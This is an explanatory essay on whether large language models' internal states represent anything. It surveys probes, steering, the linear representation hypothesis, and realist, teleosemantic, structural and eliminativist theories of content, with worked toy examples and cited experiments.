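# Do the internal states of large language models represent anything, and what fixes what they represent?

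## What a direction in a language model is, and what it would be for one to have content

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, does arithmetic on them and produces more text. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers that go along with specific things, such as whether a film review is favourable, whether a statement is true, or where the pieces are on a game board. They usually describe this by saying that the model "represents" the sentiment, the truth or the board. That word is contentious in philosophy, where people have argued since the nineteenth century about how a state inside a thinker can be about something outside it. Philosophers now disagree about whether a language model's internal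 states are about anything.

### From text to activations

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model assigns each token a starting list of numbers. Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer, in which these lists pass through a stack of layers. The central operation at each layer is attention, which mixes information from other tokens into each token's list, weighted by relevance (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the list for "it" take on information about the class. A second component then processes each token's list separately. Both components add their results to the list instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this running total the residual stream in their survey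 of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. In a large model the list has thousands of entries, and we can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

An algorithm, rather than a person, sets a model's weights, the numbers that govern its arithmetic and stay fixed when it is used. In pre-training, the algorithm runs the model over a body of text, often trillions of words long, and has it assign a probability to every possible next token. Given "To be or not to", a good model puts most of its probability on "be". After each prediction, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers therefore train it further on examples of good responses,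 and then on human rankings of its answers, which favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

The fact that training rewards predicting tokens does not show that predicting tokens is all that goes on inside a language model. Millière and Buckner call the inference from one to the other the redescription fallacy. The training objective shaped the system but does not fully describe it, and the inference also leaves out post-training.

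### Directions, probes and steering

A direction is a vector in the space of activations that stays the same whatever text the model is processing. The projection of an activation *h* onto a direction *v* is a single number that measures how far *h* points along *v*. We calculate it by multiplying the matching entries of *h* and *v* and adding up the results.

One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries. A researcher collects activations from sentences with a known property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, and trains the probe to predict that property. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about grammatical number. A cruder method is to subtract the average activation for one group of sentences from the average for the other.

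A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network, trained without labels, that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of directions. Its training penalises bad reconstructions and the total amount of the directions used in each one, so that for any given token nearly all of them contribute nothing. The researcher then labels a direction by looking at the texts where it contributes a lot. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known result, a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased its contribution, the model's text drifted towards the topic of the bridge.

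The number of directions can be much larger than the number of entries in an activation. The usual reason given is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more directions than it has dimensions by placing them almost, but not exactly, at right angles. Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that sparse autoencoders can yield interpretable directions without superposition. The number of directions also depends on the experimenter's choices, since one direction may split into several finer ones under different settings.

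Turning a direction up or down is called steering. While the model runs, the researcher replaces *h* with

*h′* = *h* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength, and lets the later layers carry on from the altered activation.

Suppose activations have two entries instead of thousands, and a probe has found the direction *v* = (0.8, 0.6), with positive projections for favourable reviews and negative ones for hostile reviews. At the end of some review the activation is *h* = (3, 1). Its projection is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3, so the probe classifies the review as favourable. Steering with α = −5 changes the activation to *h′* = (3 − 4, 1 − 3) = (−1, −2), whose projection is −0.8 − 1.2 = −2. Because *v* has length 1, the projection falls by exactly 5. The part of the activation at right angles to *v* stays at (0.6, −0.8). Suppose too that the model would have continued with praise without steering, but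 continues with a complaint after it.

On these texts, the projection onto *v* correlates with sentiment, and changing the projection shifts the output accordingly. A researcher would normally conclude that the model represents sentiment along *v* and uses it in choosing what to write, but this is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

The reading alone would have shown even less, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use to produce its output. Lee and colleagues therefore separate a claim about formation (a simple classifier can recover the property from the activation) from a claim about use (later computation relies on it). Steering provides evidence about use, but a push of −5 may also produce an activation that no ordinary text would produce, and then the result is weak evidence about what the model does without steering.

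Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the direction a probe measures and the direction a researcher adds are different kinds of mathematical object, even when the same numbers, say (0.8, 0.6), describe both. If someone records the first entry of every activation in units half as large, (3, 1) becomes (6, 1), though the model hasn't changed. The probe must then become (0.4, 0.6) to still give 3, while the steering vector must become (1.6, 0.6) to still have the same effect, so the same numbers no longer describe both. Yao and colleagues find different objects treated as one direction in a well-known study of how models refuse requests, which used one vector both as a quantity to add, where its length matters, and as a line to erase, where it doesn't. Both interventions worked, but concluding that they reveal a single "refusal direction"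 requires a further assumption about how to measure angles and lengths.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions. If it is right, projecting an internal state onto a direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction strengthens the concept's presence. The idea owes much to an older finding about word vectors, that the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

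The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept a model deals with. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls this form "almost certainly false" for transformers. For instance, at least two models represent the days of the week on a circle, which needs two dimensions rather than a single direction. The weak form covers only some concepts. Much evidence supports it, but it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the concepts covered.

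Lee and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis for one model, one location in it, one property and one set of texts at a time, instead of asking whether it is true in general. Results do vary with these factors. In two models, the relation between a country and its capital has a linear form but the relation between a company and its chief executive does not, apparently because countries and their capitals appear together more often in the training text. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the conversation so far can matter too. Barez and colleagues seem right that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

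If a straight line can represent something, presumably a circle can too, so the philosophical dispute does not depend on which shape a model uses. Directions are just the candidates that most experiments have studied.

### Vehicle and content

Interpretability researchers say they look for "features", but they use the word both for things inside the network and for things in its input. Iwan Williams collected examples in a post titled *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. A founding paper of the field describes features as "connected by weights", which places them inside the network, but elsewhere mentions "dog related features, including heads", meaning parts of the dog in the picture. The inconsistency persists, with Barez and colleagues using "feature" for a geometric structure in the space of activations and Lee and colleagues using it for a concept or relation in the input.

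In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend the distinction philosophers of mind draw between vehicle and content. On a map, the ink lines are the vehicle, and the layout of the land is the content. In the toy case, the vehicle would be the activation's position along *v*, and the content, if there is any, would be something like *this review is favourable*. The vehicle has the causal effects. A sparse-autoencoder feature is thus a candidate vehicle, and its label is a hypothesis about its content.

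A researcher can learn a lot about the vehicle, such as its layer, its direction and the effects of steering, without establishing anything definite about its content. The researcher must still settle whether the state has content at all and, if it does, what gives it that content rather than another. *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea, 2013) divides the subject into the same two questions.

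Two people can agree on every measurement in the toy case and still disagree about whether the direction represents anything, or about what it represents. One may hold that the direction is just a link in a causal chain, like a gear in a clock. Another may grant that it represents something but hold that the content is *approving words are likely to come next*, which is about text rather than anyone's opinion of a film.

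The choice of labels can affect whether probes find a linear representation. Researchers trained a small model only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, then trained linear probes to recover the board from its activations. Probes that labelled pieces "black" or "white" were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, which nearly led to the conclusion that no linear representation existed. Probes that labelled pieces "mine" or "yours", from the standpoint of the player to move, reached 99 per cent accuracy.

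But better labels will not always settle the matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two models may have similar patterns of activation while responding to different properties of the input. Internal states can match some state of affairs without representing it.

### Why content needs a way of being wrong

A state with content represents things as being a certain way, and it misrepresents them if they are not that way. Its correctness condition is the circumstance in which it represents accurately, which Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* calls a "satisfaction condition". For example, if a smoke machine on a stage sets off a smoke alarm, the signal is a false alarm, because people installed the alarm to warn of fires. The smoke itself does not misrepresent anything, since it is only an effect of whatever produced it.

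Correlation alone cannot determine what a state represents, because it leaves no room for error. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog. Flies trigger a certain state in the frog's brain, and bees sometimes do too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents *fly or bee*, and the frog is never mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as a problem that any theory of content for machine learning must solve.

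The toy direction raises the same problem. Suppose a sarcastic reviewer writes "A triumph. I slept through most of it", and the projection is 3. The state is wrong if its content is *the reviewer liked the film*, but if its content is *the text contains words of praise*, the state is right and the researcher's label was wrong. Unless something determines which content the state has, there is no fact about whether an error occurred. Egan concludes more generally that an account that cannot give states determinate content cannot allow for misrepresentation either.

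Millière and Buckner describe a way to test whether a false internal state caused a model's error. When the model wrongly produces a plural verb for a singular subject, a researcher checks whether the probe classifies the activation as plural. If it does, the researcher shifts the activation to the singular side, leaves everything else unchanged, and sees whether the model now produces the correct verb. Success would be good evidence that a false internal state caused the mistake, but only for someone who already has grounds for saying that the state is supposed to be about the subject's number. The main proposal for such grounds combines the information a state carries, the system's use of it, and a history of selection.

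### Content without a mind

None of this requires that a language model understand anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some internal states of language models represent the world, and state that this does not entail a mind, understanding of language or consciousness. Similarly, a person walking down a busy street adjusts each step to the path and to other people, mostly without noticing. Shea holds in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that the processes responsible involve states about the world, and sets consciousness aside as a separate problem.

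Belief also requires more than content. A belief and an arsonist's intention can both have the content *the house is on fire*, but they differ in what they do in the rest of the system. A direction could therefore represent that a statement is true without being one of the model's beliefs.

The meaning of a model's output is a separate question from the content of its internal states. When a model outputs "Paris is the capital of France", the sentence may get its meaning from the people who wrote the training text, even if no state inside the model has content. A direction might also have content that no output ever expresses.

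### Four positions

Realists hold that some internal states have content because of objective facts about the model, its training and its surroundings, whether or not anyone interprets them. Eliminativists hold that the states have causes and effects but no content, so a complete account of the toy direction would mention only what changes the projection and what the projection changes. Deflationists in Egan's sense accept that the vehicles are real but regard content as a gloss that the explainer adds to suit a particular explanation. They need not take a position on whether chatbots have minds. Pluralists hold that there is more than one legitimate kind of vehicle, content or content-fixing relation. Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* argues for pluralism about vehicles, counting directions and the distances between activations as vehicles.

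## Realism: content fixed by information, use and training history

A realist who says the toy sentiment direction represents a reviewer's opinion must identify the facts that make this true, and those facts must hold whether or not a researcher ever examines the model. Realists usually start by requiring that the state carry information about what it represents and that the system use that information. A state could meet both requirements and still be unable to misrepresent anything, so most realists add a third, about how the state arose.

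### Information and use

Information has an exact meaning here. The entropy *H* of a variable measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*).

Suppose half the sentences in a test have singular subjects and half have plural ones, so we start with 1 bit of uncertainty about the grammatical number of each subject. If a probe of the model's activations is right 90% of the time for both kinds, its answer leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information about grammatical number. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a probe's score sets a lower bound on the information in the activations. A low score therefore shows little,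 because a better probe might still find the information.

Information is far too common to be sufficient for content, and it is also symmetrical. If an activation carries information about a sentence, the sentence carries just as much about the activation, yet nobody thinks the sentence is about the activation. Realists therefore add the use condition, which Millière and Buckner take to require that altering the state changes the system's behaviour in a way that makes sense given the supposed content.

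Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, expands the two requirements into four. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. "Robust" means that small changes in circumstances would not disrupt the behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto. Someone who can use the map only to soak up spilt milk is not exploiting its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it, but its owner does nothing related to that ink, so the map does not represent it. Yetman claims that the four conditions are jointly sufficient for representation and leaves open whether all are necessary.

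Yetman borrows Shea's answer to why we should talk about content when a complete physical description would do. Suppose a squirrel reaches a bird feeder along a fence one day and down a branch the next. A description of its nerves and muscles would differ each time, but a state that represents the feeder's location explains both trips in the same way. Shea expects such states to exist because processes like natural selection and learning favour outcomes that a system can reach in varied conditions, and a good way to reach them is to rely on internal states that match the surroundings.

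### The disjunction problem

Adding the use condition does not solve the disjunction problem, because the frog's state makes it snap at bees just as it does at flies. *The Concept of Representation in ML* takes a second ambiguity from Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who named the disjunction problem. A dog causes a brain state by way of a pattern of reflected light and an image on the retina, and the brain state carries information about all three. For a language model, a similar chain runs from a film through a viewer's opinion and the words of a review to the tokens.

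Yetman's four conditions do not remove the ambiguity. The frog's snapping is robustly related to flies, to small dark moving things and to flies-or-bees, so the conditions hold for all three. Yetman stays neutral on whether language models represent features of text or of the wider world, and the conditions seem unable to settle that question. Meeting them is much better evidence that a state represents something than of what it represents.

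Fodor's own solution relies on an asymmetry between causes. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* with a mule painted to look like a zebra. The mule can trigger someone's concept of a zebra only because zebras do, but zebras would trigger it even if painted mules did not, so the concept is about zebras. This account may not give realists the answer they want for language models. The toy direction responds to sarcastic praise because it responds to approving words, and it may respond to sincere praise for the same reason. The direction would then represent the words rather than the reviewer's opinion.

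### What a state is for

Most realists distinguish what a state happens to respond to from what it is for. A heart thumps and pumps blood, but only pumping is its function, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. An effect that explains why a thing has lasted is called its selected function. According to teleosemantics, which bases content on selected functions, a state represents what it has the function of tracking and misrepresents when something else triggers it.

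Iwan Williams (2025) sets out Shea's version in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Frogs snap at small black flying things, but the habit lasted because enough of those things were flies, or at least food. The properties that explain why the habit lasted also determine what counts as success. A frog that swallows an inedible speck has therefore failed, even if every part of it worked as usual.

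On Shea's theory, any of three processes can make a behaviour last because of its results: natural selection, contribution to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. Training a language model is literally a case of learning from feedback, since it tends to keep arrangements of weights that reduce error and discard those that increase it. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge one difference from evolution, which is that mutations are random whereas the training algorithm moves the weights towards lower error. They consider the difference irrelevant because both processes set a standard of success. That seems right, since the theory requires a behaviour's effects to explain why it lasts but doesn't require the variation to be random.

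Real training histories are messier. As Harding notes, pre-training and later tuning have different objectives, so a state may have persisted for one reason at first and another later. It is also unclear whether anything a model picks up from its prompt, with its weights unchanged, has stabilised in the relevant sense. Training can also produce by-products that have no function, as evolution produced the sound of the heartbeat, so a direction's presence in a trained model does not show that it has a function.

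Philosophers who agree that selection helps fix content can still disagree about what a state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Karen Neander takes a toad's prey-catching states to represent small, dark, moving objects, although those states were useful because they helped toads catch flies. If a toad snaps at a lead pellet, its state is accurate on Neander's view but mistaken if the content is *fly* or *food*. A selection history thus rules out many candidate contents but doesn't always leave just one. Philosophers likewise dispute whether pre-training selects a language model's states for tracking text or for tracking what the text is about.

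### Swampman

Tying content to history has the odd consequence that a being without the right history represents nothing, however it behaves. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by pure chance, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself, called Swampman. *What really lives in the swamp* states the objection that philosophers have drawn from this story: Swampman gives thoughtful answers to questions, which is about as clear a case of representing as we could ask for, but his states have no selection history, so a theory that requires one must be wrong.

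According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. They acquire it once he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. This concession is less damaging than it seems, because content is meant to explain success and failure, and a creature that has existed for one second has no record of either. Defenders of teleosemantics also argue that science, rather than intuition, should decide what belongs to a scientific kind. Swampman looks human, for example, but he isn't a member of *Homo sapiens* because he has no ancestors.

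If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained language model, every probe and steering experiment would give the same results on both models. On Shea's view, though, only the trained model would have states with content on its first run. An ordinary copy of the trained model would count as trained, because its weights result from the training. On this view, experiments on a finished model can never establish content by themselves, and a researcher also needs to know how the model came about.

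This demand is manageable for language models because developers know the training objective and keep records. But Rosa Cao observes that accounts based on learning and evolution are in tension with practice in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers posit representations freely. A realist who shares that worry could adopt Buckner's alternative, on which a state represents whatever the system's own error correction would make it indicate better over time. Swampman's states could then have content immediately, provided he can learn, but a language model with fixed weights would be a harder case.

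### The test for grammatical number

Millière and Buckner, building on Harding's work, describe a test for grammatical number that shows how much of this researchers can settle by experiment. In a sentence that begins "The key to the cabinets", the subject is singular, but the plural noun next to the verb may push a model towards "are".

The researcher first needs a probe that reads the subject's number accurately on new sentences, which satisfies the information condition.

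Next, the researcher removes the information about number and leaves everything else in the activations alone. If the model was using that information, it should now fail to choose correctly between singular and plural verbs. In an example that Harding takes from a referee, the model starts with 99 per cent on "is" and 1 per cent on "are". A shift to 50 per cent each is what we'd expect if the model no longer has the information about number. A change to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were" would be no evidence of use, because the verb's number would still be right and only its tense would have changed. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues, who erased number information from a model's activations and found that agreement got worse.

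Removing information about number without disturbing anything else is difficult, because the same activations carry information about many properties. An intervention aimed at number might also scramble the information about which noun is the subject, and agreement would then fail for that reason instead. Harding therefore requires that no plausible probe can still recover number after the intervention, while probes for other properties give nearly the same readings as before. Nobody can train a probe for every other property, so experimenters have to choose which ones to test. A useful check is to test the model on sentences where number could not matter. If it does worse on those too, the intervention has damaged something else. Harding also allows that two properties may be too closely correlated for any intervention to separate, and that it may then be indeterminate which one the activations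 represent. A realist has to accept that the content of some states will be indeterminate in this way.

The last part of the test is the repair described earlier. When the model gives a singular subject a plural verb, the researcher changes the plural reading to singular and checks whether the model then produces a singular verb. Millière and Buckner propose this method but report no result for it. Giulianelli, Harding and others had already published work in 2018 on using probes to both investigate and improve how language models track agreement.

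Everything so far is empirical, including the probe's accuracy, the failure after removal, the plural reading on the faulty sentence and the repair. Calling the plural value *false* goes further. Consider three candidates for the state's content on the faulty sentence:

- *The subject is plural.* This is false.
- *The next verb in the text is plural.* This is also false, provided the writer continued grammatically.
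- *This model is about to produce a plural verb.* This is true.

The repair would work under any of the three. If the state concerns what the model is about to produce, changing the state should change what the model produces. The state might also be an instruction to produce a plural verb, and instructions are neither true nor false. Yetman gives conditions only for states that describe, which excludes instructions.

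Choosing between the candidates requires a theory of function. If training kept the state because it tracked the subject's number, and this tracking led to correct verbs, then the first candidate is correct and the model's error was a misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner therefore treat the repair as a diagnostic that cannot itself set the standard of correctness.

Harding stipulates a standard of correctness. The researcher chooses a task and a measure of how good the outputs are, and a state is correct or incorrect relative to that task. This is enough to organise experiments, which is all Harding intends. But another choice of task might give the same state a different content, so a realist needs the task to come from the model's history instead of the researcher's interests. This requirement is probably easiest to meet for grammar, since a model that gets agreement wrong predicts text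 badly. Millière and Buckner think that next-word prediction puts strong pressure on internal states to track grammatical roles.

Some philosophers do without a separate criterion for error. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), call Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes, and Yetman drops it. Yetman also objects to Shea's link between representation and success, arguing that someone who always lines up a map of Toronto the wrong way round will robustly fail to navigate but still has a map. That is true, but the map has a history of its own, because people drew it to guide travellers. Training would probably remove a network state that reliably led to bad outputs, so the objection has less force for language models than for maps.

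### Structural correspondence

A state might also be about something through structural correspondence, a match between relations among internal states and relations among the things they stand for. A point on a map, for example, need not carry any information on its own, as long as the relations between the points match the relations between the places. In a rat's hippocampus, each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in one particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to be active together. Williams describes models of route planning in which the rat's brain finds the shortest path to a goal by running through this pattern while the rat stays still.

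Suppose a language model's activations for cities A, B and C are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4). The distances between these activations are 3 from A to B, 4 from B to C and 5 from A to C. If the corresponding distances between the cities are 300, 400 and 500 kilometres, the activations form an accurate map with a scale of 100 kilometres per unit.

Three vectors whose distances are in the same proportions as those between three cities are an equally accurate map of any other three things with those proportions, perhaps including three asteroids in a distant galaxy. If we require only that the distances have the same order, from nearest pair to farthest, then any three vectors can be matched to any three cities. One of the six ways of pairing them will work, as long as the distances within each group are unequal. Accidental matches are rarer with more cities, but general proofs show that mappings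 are too easy to find when nothing restricts them.

A correspondence therefore gives a state content only if the system uses it, and Williams, following Shea, divides this requirement into two conditions. First, later processing must be causally sensitive to the relations between the vectors. Shea contrasts this with the colour of neurons. Slight differences in hue between brain cells might happen to match something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to hue. In the toy case, a researcher asks the model whether B or C is nearer to A, and it answers B. The researcher then moves B's vector to (6, 0), farther from A than C is. If the answer changes to C, the processing is sensitive to distance. If the model still answers B, it may be relying on a stored association between the names.

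Secondly, the model's success must depend on how well the vectors match *the cities*, but it may instead depend on how well they match the statistics of text. Writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so the statistics of city names roughly reflect geography, and the match with the real map could be a side effect of a match with those statistics. Williams raises the same possibility about colour. In text-only models, the activations for colour words modestly match the similarities between the colours themselves, but this may be because of which other words appear near words like "turquoise" and "navy".

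To test whether the vectors represent the real map or the pattern in the text, a researcher needs a case where the two differ. Suppose A and C are both large ports, and writers pair them so often that they are the closest pair in the text, though they are the farthest apart on the ground. The researcher shifts the vectors slightly towards the real map in one run and slightly towards the pattern in the text in another, and sees which shift helps the model more. Williams uses the model's training history to decide what counts as helping. For a model that has only learned to predict text, the standard is probable continuations, and for one that human ratings have pushed towards truth, it is true answers. The structural theory therefore needs selected functions just as much as the informational theory does.

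The evidence for sensitivity is encouraging but patchy. Williams describes a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that models answer questions about capital cities partly by adding a particular vector. They took that vector from the step between "Poland" and "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing "China", which pushed the model towards "Beijing". Often the right city moved up the model's ranking but didn't become the output, and in 37 per cent of cases adding the vector had no effect.

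Chen and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to addressing success. They found directions for latitude and longitude in two models and pushed the activations for a city along them. Pushing away from the city's true position made the model's answers about which country it was in much worse, while pushing towards it helped only a little. Williams objects that both models had learned only to predict text, so the experimenters should have scored how probable the answers were instead of how true. Williams also objects that they tested no rival structure in the text, and concludes that a text-only model could represent the world through structural correspondence, but that nobody has yet shown that one does. The second objection seems more serious. Rescoring the answers would be easy, but without testing a rival, the experiment cannot show whether the structure in the models corresponds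 to the world or to how people write about it.

### Whether five conditions add up to one theory

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from the leading accounts of mental representation and argue that language models meet all five. If they are right, a realist does not have to decide which account is correct.

| Condition | Evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states carry information | Probes recover the board position with an error rate of 1.7 per cent | Activations of a model trained on Othello moves |
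| The states have causal powers | Features for a rhyming word become active before the model writes the line that ends in it | Activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Reasoning follows familiar human patterns | Judgements about whether an odd object counts as a mop resemble people's judgements | Answers from GPT-4 |
| Internal structure mirrors outside structure | After examples of some compass directions or colours, the model works out the others | Answers from GPT-3 |
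| A selective process produced the states | Training retains weights that reduce error | Language models in general |

No single system appears in every row of the right-hand column, and two of the rows concern answers, from which internal states can only be inferred. Most theories of content require one state to meet several conditions at once, so evidence that different states each meet one condition doesn't show that any one state meets them all. Teleosemantics is more demanding, because it also requires that training kept this particular state *because* it carried this particular information. Goldstein and Levinstein's argument about selection concerns weights, which last, but they ascribe content to activations, which exist only during a computation. The weights produce the activations, so the two are connected, but researchers have to establish that connection for each state.

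They could reply that nothing suggests some of the conditions hold without the others, and some of their other examples do combine several. The best example may be a small transformer trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues, who trained it, found that the model places numbers on a circle and adds by moving round it. They also found that it first memorised its training examples and only later came to use this general method. The example combines structure, mechanism and history, although the model is tiny.

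A harder problem is that theories on which a state has content can differ over what that content is, as they do for the toad and the pellet. If five theories all attribute content to a state but differ in this way, they don't settle when the state is mistaken. Goldstein and Levinstein concede part of this, since they grant that structure alone may not fix truth conditions. They also accept that their conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some degree. They claim that language models meet them to a much higher degree. This supports the general view that models have representations better than it supports any particular claim about what a given direction represents.

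A realist would do better to test one state against every condition. The most promising candidate is the state that carries a subject's grammatical number. Probes can read it, erasing it harms agreement, and getting the number right improves prediction. A realist would still need to correct the same model's naturally occurring errors by changing this state, and to check copies saved during training for evidence that the state developed because it improved agreement.

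## Eliminativism: internal states with causes and effects but no content

Eliminativists deny that a direction has any content, so they don't have to explain what fixes it, as realists do. "Eliminativism" covers three claims, and someone can accept one without the others.

The boldest is that language models have no states with content. A more cautious claim concerns explanation: interpretability researchers would lose nothing if they stopped talking about content, whether or not the states have any. The most modest is a proposal about words, that "representation" in this field should mean only "causal mediator", a part of the model through which the input affects the output. (Cognitive scientists also use "eliminativism" for the unrelated view that theories of cognition can do without symbols, which *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) rejects.)

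Many researchers already use words in roughly the way eliminativists propose. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) classifies interpretability research by the kind of mediator it studies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" may refer to neurons, directions or parts of circuits, whose only common trait is that researchers can intervene on them. Neither paper denies that mediators have content. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that machine learning researchers make the word "representation" vacuous by applying it to any causal intermediary.

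Redefining the word also leaves open what, if anything, the states represent. We could agree to call road signs "painted metal" and still ask what they mean. A causal description may even help answer the question, since according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), we can sometimes tell what a state represents from its causal role. Because of its place in the computation, part of a network might represent that two facial expressions match, but only if the network's inputs and outputs already have content.

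The best arguments for eliminativism come from philosophers who draw narrower conclusions, so an eliminativist has to add at least one premise to each argument.

### Sensitivity to statistics

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, argues from simplicity:

1. A system understands meaning only if the contents of its states help to explain how it works and what it does.
2. People use words meaningfully, so the patterns in which words occur together correlate strongly with what the words mean.
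3. A model that predicts words will therefore carry information about meanings, even if it is sensitive only to those patterns.
4. This sensitivity is enough to explain why the model's output looks meaningful.
5. We should prefer the simpler explanation, which is the one that doesn't mention meanings.

One of Titus's examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. People tend to judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Sudeep Bhatia found the same pattern in three older models that assign each word a vector. The average vector for Linda's description was closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller". Bhatia suggested that similar vectors might underlie the human judgement. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's occur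 near the word "feminist" more often, so nothing in the model needs to stand for what a feminist is.

Titus gives two reasons to doubt that causal abstraction experiments show that a model's internal states have content. In these experiments, researchers write down a simple causal model of a task, look for parts of the network that match its variables, and change those parts to see whether the output changes as predicted. Geiger and colleagues did this in 2021 with a version of BERT, an early language model. Titus first objects that developers had trained this version on hand-labelled examples of the kind of structure the researchers then found, so the result is weak evidence about models that only learned to predict text. The second objection is that a rival causal model, whose variables track which words occur together, might fit as well or better. This objection is a good one, and it applies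 far beyond BERT. Williams likewise asks that the experiment on latitude and longitude rule out this kind of rival.

But Titus's conclusion is weaker than eliminativism. Titus admits not having shown that models lack what understanding requires, and sets aside what representation is. Titus also says that word-vector models learn to represent similarities in where words occur, which would be content about text. Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023), in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, also explain fluent output by patterns of language use rather than mental capacities, but they too describe language models as modelling those patterns.

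An eliminativist would have to apply the argument from simplicity to every kind of content. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that this can work in *Deflating Deflationism*. They discuss whether language models have minds, and use "deflationism" for the view that the models don't, rather than for Egan's view of content. They argue that explaining a model's behaviour without mental states counts against its having them only if that explanation competes with the one that uses mental states, and is better. Most people accept that neurons explain human behaviour at one level without concluding that beliefs explain nothing. Similarly, "it just predicts the next token" does not compete with "it does arithmetic", because predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task. The token-prediction explanation also fits any output, so we can't use it to predict which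 tasks a model will fail.

Both points apply to content as much as to minds. If a full account of a language model's matrix multiplications showed that the model had no content, a full account of a brain's neurons would show the same about the brain. Titus's own argument partly escapes this objection, because "the model follows word patterns" and "the model follows meanings" are competing explanations that predict different results wherever the patterns and the meanings differ. In the Linda case, Titus can also name the pattern responsible. Where nobody can name one in advance, "it's all statistics" is compatible with every possible result, so it doesn't support eliminativism.

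### Memorisation and look-up

A more specific proposal is that a language model stores patterns from its training text and retrieves them. A look-up table, which lists an output for each input, can do any finite task that another system does by processing representations. Neural networks can also memorise a great deal, including large sets of random data. If retrieval explains a model's answers, there is no need to posit representations to explain them.

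Yetman finds this view in several critics of language models, including Emily Bender and colleagues, who described a model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences from its training data. Yetman acknowledges that this phrase may describe only the model's task, which is to combine tokens according to their probabilities. Only a claim about how the model does that task would conflict with its having representations, so some of these critics may not hold the strict view.

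If a model only looks things up, as the strict view holds, it should fail on inputs unlike those it has stored. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, cannot supply 13 × 12. Yetman describes two experiments in which models did not fail on such inputs.

In the first, the researchers who had trained a model on Othello moves retrained it with a quarter of the tree of possible games missing. They then tested it on ordinary games, many of which included positions that were not in its training data. It made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for the best model with full training.

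In the other experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave a model 60 examples in its prompt, each pairing a colour's numerical code with its name, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among the model's three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between the colours stayed the same, the model scored 36 per cent. When they shuffled the names at random, it scored only 13 per cent. The model was unlikely to have seen either the rotated or the shuffled pairings in training, but it did badly only on the shuffled ones, which did not preserve the relations between the colours.

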